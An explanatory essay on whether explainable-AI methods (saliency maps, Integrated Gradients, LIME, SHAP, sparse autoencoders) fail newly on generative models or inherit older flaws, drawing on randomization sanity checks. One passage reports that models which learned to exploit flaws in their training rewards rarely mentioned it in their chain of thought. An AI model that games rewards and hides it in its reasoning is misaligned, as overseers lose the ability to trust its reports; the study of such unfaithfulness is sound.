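# Are the failures of AI explanation methods new to generative models, or inherited from older attribution methods?

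## Explanation methods and the claim that they broke down

Explainable AI (XAI) is the area of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a given output. Most of its methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. The most familiar of these methods are feature attribution methods, which give each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

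The best-known attribution methods date from 2013 to 2017, some years before large language models came into general use, and their inventors tested them mainly on classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. Researchers had already found serious failures on classifiers. In the sanity checks of 2018, for instance, some saliency maps hardly changed when the experimenters replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers. These findings cast doubt on the first half of the common claim that explanation methods worked on classifiers and broke down on generative models. Some of the failures on generative models may be old ones that nobody fixed, and others may occur only in generative models.

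### Classifiers and models that generate text

A classifier takes one input and returns one score for each class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a typical example, an image network trained on 1.2 million photographs to return scores for 1,000 classes. To explain the network's output for a photograph, one picks a single score, such as the one for a breed of dog, and asks which pixels most affected it.

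An autoregressive language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. For a prompt $x$ and a reply of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product of the separate steps:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

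A reply of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 predictions, and each one after the first depends partly on text the model has already produced. Anyone explaining "the output" of such a model first has to decide whether they mean a token, a sentence or the whole answer.

### The methods

**Gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the size of each weight tells how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

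$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel (in a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels). The intuition is that a pixel matters if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

**Gradient times input.** This method multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, giving $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$, where $F$ is the model's output. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Like any gradient, it is limited because it uses only the slope at the input itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable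 example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. This $f$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both the plain gradient and gradient times input give $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

The problem occurs in trained networks as well as toy functions. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contain both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the sequence they show, gradient times input misses GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, marks both patterns.

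**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to collect the gradient along a whole path. The user chooses a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image, or for text a zero embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

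$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The score for $x$ is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which is the full change in the output. This is an example of completeness, the property that the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

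Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two variables that play identical roles. The method is a little less inevitable than the proof makes it look, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each such characterization fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. The user also chooses the baseline, and a score relative to a black image measures something different from a score relative to a grey one.

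**LIME.** The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for models whose insides are out of reach. To explain how a classifier scored a document, LIME deletes words at random to make many damaged copies, runs the classifier on each copy and records the scores. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

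$$\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $z$ a damaged copy, $z'$ the list of ones and zeros recording which words it kept, $\pi_x(z)$ the closeness of the copy to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ a penalty limiting how many words the explanation may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. The method relies on the idea that a curved surface looks flat from close up. For images, LIME switches patches of similar pixels on and off instead of words. With 5,000 copies, explaining a random forest took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

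**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. The players here are the features, the set of all of them is $F$ (no longer the model), and the payout is the model's prediction:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

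The term $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature's score is how much the prediction changes when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up to a prediction, only this one has all three of these properties: the sum matches the model's output exactly, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves that feature's contribution the same or larger.

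But the sum runs over all subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Lundberg and Lee wrote that exact computation "is challenging" and offered approximations. The main one, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does but with weights that lead to the Shapley value. It usually also assumes that the features are independent, an assumption that doesn't hold for words in a sentence.

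Two well-founded methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller variable along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation raises one variable at a time and averages over the two possible orders. Whichever variable is raised second lifts the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

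**Attention weights.** Language models of the Transformer type compute attention weights in the course of their ordinary work, so reading them costs nothing extra. In the notation of Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, the model turns each token into a query, a key and a value, stacks these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and computes

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

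where $d_q$ is the length of a query. The softmax term is a table of weights. Each row sums to one and records how much every token counts in the new representation of one token. It is tempting to take a large weight for an important word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, rejected that reading, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the verdict depends on what one means by explanation.

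The sparse autoencoder is one of two newer approaches that do not score the input. Researchers train this second network to rewrite a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) as a few active features. People then try to name each feature, so that the explanation consists of concepts.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. It reads like an explanation, but the model produces it token by token, like any other text. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that its faithfulness remains unclear.

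### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks convincing to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the two differ. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94 percent of unseen posts right. LIME attributed one of its decisions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are absurd grounds for thinking that a text concerns atheism, but the classifier apparently did rely on them. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it was both implausible and faithful, whereas a more sensible-looking list of words would have hidden the classifier's defect.

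Language models raise the opposite concern, that their explanations are plausible but not faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that these models are good at producing explanations that sound coherent to users but don't necessarily match how the model reached its answer, and that the demand for friendly interfaces may increase plausibility and reduce faithfulness. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measures the gap by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. On medical questions, this method found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the model.

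In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because they thought a yes-or-no standard was potentially unrealistic. The degree is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the field as relying on proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

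That difficulty is older than large language models. Simonyan and colleagues tested their saliency maps by using them to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with the winner's 29.9 percent, although their network had not been given object locations in training. This respectable result shows that the maps tend to fall on the object, but not that the network relied on those pixels, since a network may also use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same objection to scoring maps against hand-drawn boxes. They turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that separated errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or the side effects of altering the input.

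The meaning of "faithful" has also shifted. When Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "locally faithful", they meant that the simple model gives about the same outputs as the classifier on inputs near the one being explained. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, asks that an explanation reflect the internal mechanisms and representations that the model used. An explanation can meet the first standard and fail the second, so a claim that it is unfaithful is unclear unless the reader knows which standard is meant.

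### The dispute

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue about as strongly as anyone that explanation methods broke down. Their ICML machine-learning conference paper, *Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, examines six sets of financial rules and guidance, including the EU AI Act and those of the British, Singaporean and Hong Kong regulators. They conclude that post-hoc methods "fail systematically" on large language models. They describe the status quo as compliance theatre and call for either fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on deployment. To show the stakes, they cite the 72 percent of UK financial firms that use AI and the American credit market, which has over five trillion dollars outstanding and where lenders must explain credit refusals to customers.

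One of their technical arguments is that exact SHAP becomes infeasible when every token is a feature, because the number of evaluations grows as $2^F$, where $F$ is now the number of features. This follows from the definition of the Shapley value, and the arithmetic is right. But the growth depends on the number of features, whether or not the model is a Transformer. If switching a token off means deleting it, a prompt of eight tokens has $2^8=256$ versions, which anyone can run. A prompt of 100 tokens has about $10^{30}$. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues used an image of that size in 2017 to argue that the Shapley approach takes too much computation for deep networks. Exact SHAP over raw pixels was therefore already infeasible for image classifiers, and people used approximations. The argument would need evidence that the approximations have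 become worse.

Guo and colleagues also point to instability, since LIME's ranking of the features varies significantly between runs on the same input. The ranking varies because LIME draws its damaged copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues had called their method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagreed, and traced the uncertainty in LIME's explanations to the sampling around the input, among other sources. That finding was about LIME in general, and came some years before banks had language models to explain.

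The remaining argument concerns chain of thought, the text a model writes about its own reasoning. In one set of controlled experiments, only 1 of 426 explanations of biased outputs acknowledged the feature that had caused the bias. In another, models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. These figures measure behaviour, so they are better evidence than the other two arguments offer. But the classifiers of 2016 wrote no such text, so the figures cannot show that an explanation method that used to work has stopped working. They show that a newer kind of explanation is unreliable, which may be just as serious for someone who relies on explanations, such as a bank's compliance officer.

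The paper makes a fair case that current methods fall short of what financial regulators ask, but a much weaker one that language models are the reason, since its objections to SHAP and LIME apply nearly word for word to image classifiers. Herrera gives a better argument that language models changed the problem. Explaining a tabular or image model meant finding out why it chose a given outcome. A language model answers in sentences, and a reader can easily mistake the answer for an account of how the model arrived at it.

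Christoph Molnar, who wrote a standard textbook on interpretable machine learning, disagrees. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post on his newsletter Mindful Modeler, he observes that a language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary. GPT-5, for example, has about 200,000 of them. Given the eight-token prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", the model's most likely next token is "No", at about 36 percent. One can use the log probability of "No" as the score to explain, delete or replace prompt tokens, and compute Shapley values as for any other classifier. A positive value means that a prompt token's presence made "No" more likely.

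According to Molnar, Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred calls to the model for each explained token, so a reply of 300 tokens would take some 60,000. A reply of six tokens needs six rounds and produces $8\times6=48$ scores. Users can reduce the number of calls by grouping tokens, so that a place name or a paragraph is included or removed as a unit. They can also replace a place name with another one to keep the sentence sensible, though Molnar notes that this changes what the scores mean. When he wrote, some commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude, did not provide log probabilities. Without them, the method only detects changes in the top choice and gives rougher explanations.

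Cost of this kind can rule a method out by itself. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, argue from interviews that algorithmic choices in finance have to fit budgets and latency requirements as well as regulation. But the larger gap in Molnar's argument is that it establishes only feasibility. If a language model is a classifier, the old tools can be applied to it, but they still have their old defects, so someone who doubted SHAP's explanations for images has no reason to trust its explanations for prompts more.

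Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, applied Shapley values to language models that read financial text and found that the attributions can agree with established financial reasoning. This counts against the claim that such methods always fail, but it is mostly evidence that the attributions are plausible. Agreement with experts is not a reliable sign that an explanation is faithful to the model, since the newsgroup classifier's faithful explanation disagreed with what an expert would say.

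Guo and colleagues and Molnar therefore disagree less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues ask whether the tools meet a legal standard, while Molnar asks whether one can run them. Quite possibly, one can run the tools but they do not meet the standard. Applying the same method and the same test to a classifier and a generative model would distinguish between their positions.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, also at ICML, argue that the trouble was there all along because the field developed methods before it settled what they were for. Their criticism covers sparse autoencoders as well as feature attribution. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three large conferences. The model classed 77 percent as proposing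 a new method and 11 percent as containing any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, since a manual check of 25 answers agreed with the model 88 percent of the time.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71 percent had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques, whereas only 18 percent of the conference papers were about it. Researchers have turned their attention elsewhere, while people in practice still use the older tools. Nearly a quarter of the respondents either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Three quarters still found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, which may be true but may also partly reflect who chose to answer. If this diagnosis is right, few people were in a position to check the claim that explainability worked on classifiers.

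### Sorting the failures

Progress on the dispute requires asking what causes each failure separately. A failure is *inherited* if researchers had already shown its mechanism on classifiers. An inherited failure is *amplified* if larger models or longer inputs make it worse. A failure is *new* if its mechanism needs something that a classifier lacks, such as an output that goes back in as input.

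The rule is based on mechanisms because the same symptom can have different causes. Suppose that two runs of LIME on the same chatbot question give different explanations. LIME may have drawn different damaged copies of the question, which also happens with a spam filter. Or the chatbot may have sampled a different reply the second time, so the two explanations are about different outputs and LIME did not cause the difference.

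LIME's sampling uncertainty is an inherited failure, since the 2019 analysis describes it without reference to generation. Exact Shapley values were already impractical to compute for a modestly sized image, and generative models amplify the problem because each token added to a prompt doubles the computation.

The Krusty Krab example also shows a failure that is new to generative models. After the model produces "No", its next token is a comma. Molnar's procedure explains the comma by appending "No" to the prompt, holding it fixed and perturbing only the original eight tokens. But the question mark may have helped to produce "No", and "No" may have made a comma likely. Holding "No" fixed would then leave this indirect effect out of the scores and give the question mark too little credit. An image classifier cannot fail in this way because its output, such as a score for "dog", is never added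 to its input.

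## Explanations that survive randomizing the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two randomization tests for image classifiers. One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. Each test then compares the new saliency map with the original for the same image. If the two maps match, the explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned and so can't show what it learned.

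In their medical example, someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans, trains a network on the result and gets the same explanations as from a network trained on the correct diagnoses. Those explanations did not depend on the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

Besides the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, Adebayo and colleagues tested several variations on the gradient. One is Guided Backprop. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient travels from the class score down through the layers, and a ReLU lets it through only where the ReLU was active on the way up. Guided Backprop also blocks the signal wherever it is negative:

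$$R^{l}=\mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the activity at layer $l$ and $R^l$ is the signal that reaches that layer during the backward pass. The change has no deep theoretical basis, but it makes the maps more attractive.

GradCAM computes gradients only back to the last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a stack of coarse grids $A^k$. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$ and displays $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, a blurry patch over part of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies this patch by the Guided Backprop map to recover fine detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.

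### Random weights and shuffled labels

The largest network in the experiments was Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet photographs. The others were a small convolutional network and a plain multilayer network, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they reset the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the map after each reset until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception. In independent randomization, they reset one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

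They compared the maps with four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels. One used the absolute values of the scores, and the other used the signed scores, where a pixel can count for or against the class. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, and the fourth was a correlation between summaries of the maps' edge directions.

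The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the weights did, so these methods passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, no matter how much of the network was random.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation on absolute values all reflected that resemblance. But the rank correlation on signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Independent randomization gave similar results for all these methods.

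For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues permuted the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained the networks until they matched the permuted labels on more than 95 percent of the training images. A network can only do this by memorizing, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, and the GradCAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backprop maps did change visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the digit remained clearly visible. An analyst could have mistaken such a map for a legitimate explanation of a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

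### Why the picture survives

The split result for gradient times input follows from simple arithmetic. Five neighbouring pixels in an MNIST image might have the values 0, 0, 1, 0.5 and 0, where the zeros are black background. If the trained network's gradient is (3, −1, 2, −2, 1), the scores are (0, 0, 2, −1, 0). If the gradient is replaced with random numbers, such as (−2, 4, −1, 1, 3), the scores become (0, 0, −1, 0.5, 0).

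If the signs are ignored, the two sets of scores rank the pixels identically. The background scores zero whatever the gradient is, and the brighter pixel again gets the larger score. The signs come from the gradient alone. In this example both signs flip, but over a whole image about half would agree by chance, so the signed correlation would be near zero.

Integrated Gradients has a similar multiplier, $x_i-x'_i$, in front of its integral. With a black baseline, this multiplier is the image itself. To test the effect, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially when much of the image was zero.

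The way people display the maps adds to the problem. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1. They note that a picture usually can't show the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores, which completeness ties to the model's output. Reading the signed scores is therefore safer than looking at a heat map of absolute values, because the scores at least depend on the model, although they may still be wrong.

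Guided Backprop fails for a different reason. It seems to recover part of the input image, so the user in effect gets back a cleaned-up version of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis, also from 2018, that found this, and their own results agree.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no training data and no model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. To find out how a network could produce the same effect, they analysed a very small one, which slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU to each result and adds everything up. Away from the border, the gradient of its output at pixel $(i,j)$ is

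$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit area all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, some of the values are 1 and others 0, and the gradient stands out. The filter can be random, because the outline comes from the convolution.

The derivation shows where edges can come from, but it doesn't predict which methods will fail, since the plain gradient passed on the deep networks. It also helps explain why people trusted the failing methods. The edges of a bird often match what a viewer expects a bird classifier to use, so a map of edges looks plausible whether or not it is faithful.

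### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the model. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which tend to show a single centred object.

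They put this in causal terms. The task affects both the trained model and the images on which one tests it, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

$S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a model trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map for a random model. The 2018 weight test is the case where the sum includes only the ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks that require a trained network to attend to something a random network would single out only by chance.

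In one of these, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST images and trained a network to identify the damaged ones. The Guided Backprop map of an undamaged digit now differed clearly from the map for a random network. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, each to 99 percent accuracy. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted whichever object the network had been trained to identify.

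The ImageNet version used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned to about 77 percent accuracy on these pairs produced maps that marked only the espresso. The maps for a random network and for a pretrained network not yet fine-tuned on the task marked both pictures.

This evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, which is a weakness because the 2018 experiments had shown how easily people misjudge such maps by eye. But Yona and Greenfeld had built the tasks, so they knew which object had to matter, something nobody knew for the junco.

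The two sets of results are compatible. The claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model is wrong, but on ordinary photographs, which are what most people want explained, it can still produce nearly the same picture for a trained network as for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a debugging tool has to depend on the model, but they think this requirement, once tested fairly, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

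The randomization test is weak in one respect, because a method that returned fresh noise every time would pass. Binder and colleagues (2023) made a related criticism of the cascading procedure, which randomizes layers from the output downwards. The lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the process, so they still pass along much of the image's structure. The scale of the activations also tends to survive, so a strongly active channel will probably still contribute strongly to the output. Even a faithful map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original, and ranking methods by how much their maps change would favor the noisiest ones.

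### The same test on text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the cascading test on an Inception network and on BERT, a Transformer they had fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier $x_i-x'_i$.

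On images, the multiplier accounted for much of the problem. Without it, the map looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and its SSIM with the original map was roughly half as high as with the multiplier. On text, both versions passed, because the median cosine similarity between the scores before and after randomization was close to zero.

The reason is how people use Integrated Gradients to score words. The method scores each of the hundreds of numbers in a token's embedding, and the user adds these scores to get one for the token. An embedding has no visible outline for the multiplier to copy into the explanation, and the positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare explanations with and without the multiplier.

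The study's main measurements cover only ten inputs for each network, and its BERT model is a classifier with two possible answers, so the study doesn't cover models that generate text. Still, this failure on images disappeared when the input was text, which is a reason not to assume that every failure on images carries over to language models.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the openly available Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their autoencoders represented each activation vector using 32 active features, from a set with 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions.

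An autoencoder of this kind has too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a description of it. They then give a language model the description and new passages with some words marked, and ask it to identify the passages where the marked words activate the feature. On the scale that Heap and colleagues used, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the descriptions score high, researchers usually conclude that the autoencoder has found interpretable features.

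Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the normal Pythia models and on three random versions. In the first, they redrew all the weights, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

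On the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the layers tested, while the control stayed near chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Each result is based on a sample of 100 features per autoencoder.

A random model can score this well because it still turns the same token into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore assign a feature to that token, and a language model can easily predict where the feature will be active. For example, one feature from a fully random Pythia-6.9B was active on "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The scores fell sharply in the control, which removed this regularity.

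There is also a simple mathematical reason why sparse structure can survive random weights. Suppose the input vector is a sparse mixture of directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

which is a mixture of new directions with the same sparse $z$. If language already has this structure when it enters the network, the autoencoder can find it without any help from training. In small simulations, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Transformers.

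This failure is inherited. As with gradient times input, structure in the data passes through a random network and ends up looking like something the model learned. In 2018, however, randomizing the model hardly changed the explanations themselves, whereas here the features did differ, but the average score stayed similar and hid the difference.

Heap and colleagues distinguished the trained models from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, where it was usually lower, with features tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that were active on a variety of words and still matched their descriptions well. They therefore do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training, and they recommend random models as a routine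 comparison.

The result also depends on the data, much as Yona and Greenfeld would expect. Earlier work on models of chess games found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare words tend to correspond to distinct concepts, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

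### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. The encoder determines how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from a stored direction for each feature. They froze the decoder at random values in one baseline and the encoder in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

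They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two open language models. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Concept probing tests whether a single feature can identify, for example, the sentiment of a text. In causal editing, the researchers alter features to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that others, such as the language Parisians speak, stay the same. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma:

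| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing and 0.87 against 0.90 on automated descriptions. Their table shows that these figures use the best baseline for each measure. The random decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing.

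In the paper's own significance tests, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each condition had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, and training can turn that component in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training can therefore partly align a soft-frozen direction with a real feature, far better than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a component of about 0.31.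 Probing then scored 0.637 and editing 0.681, so the scores fell only modestly. "Match" is too strong a word, but these benchmarks do seem rather insensitive to whether the directions are right.

Their experiment on artificial data is more convincing because they knew which features the data contained. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, chiefly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct its inputs well while missing most of the features. Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate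 sparse autoencoders, not as a reason to abandon them.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks produces similar false findings. To demonstrate this, they ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's activations) also predicted the sentiment better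 than chance.

The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but it gives each word a fairly consistent representation. With those representations and the labels it is trained on, the probe could probably learn by itself which words occur in bad reviews.

Méloux and colleagues propose to use random networks as the null hypothesis of a statistical test. The researcher chooses a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network and for $B$ randomized copies. The estimated p-value is

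$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where the count is the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained network. Méloux and colleagues used 20 copies. The smallest possible value is then $1/21\approx0.048$, so a finding reaches the customary threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network beats every copy.

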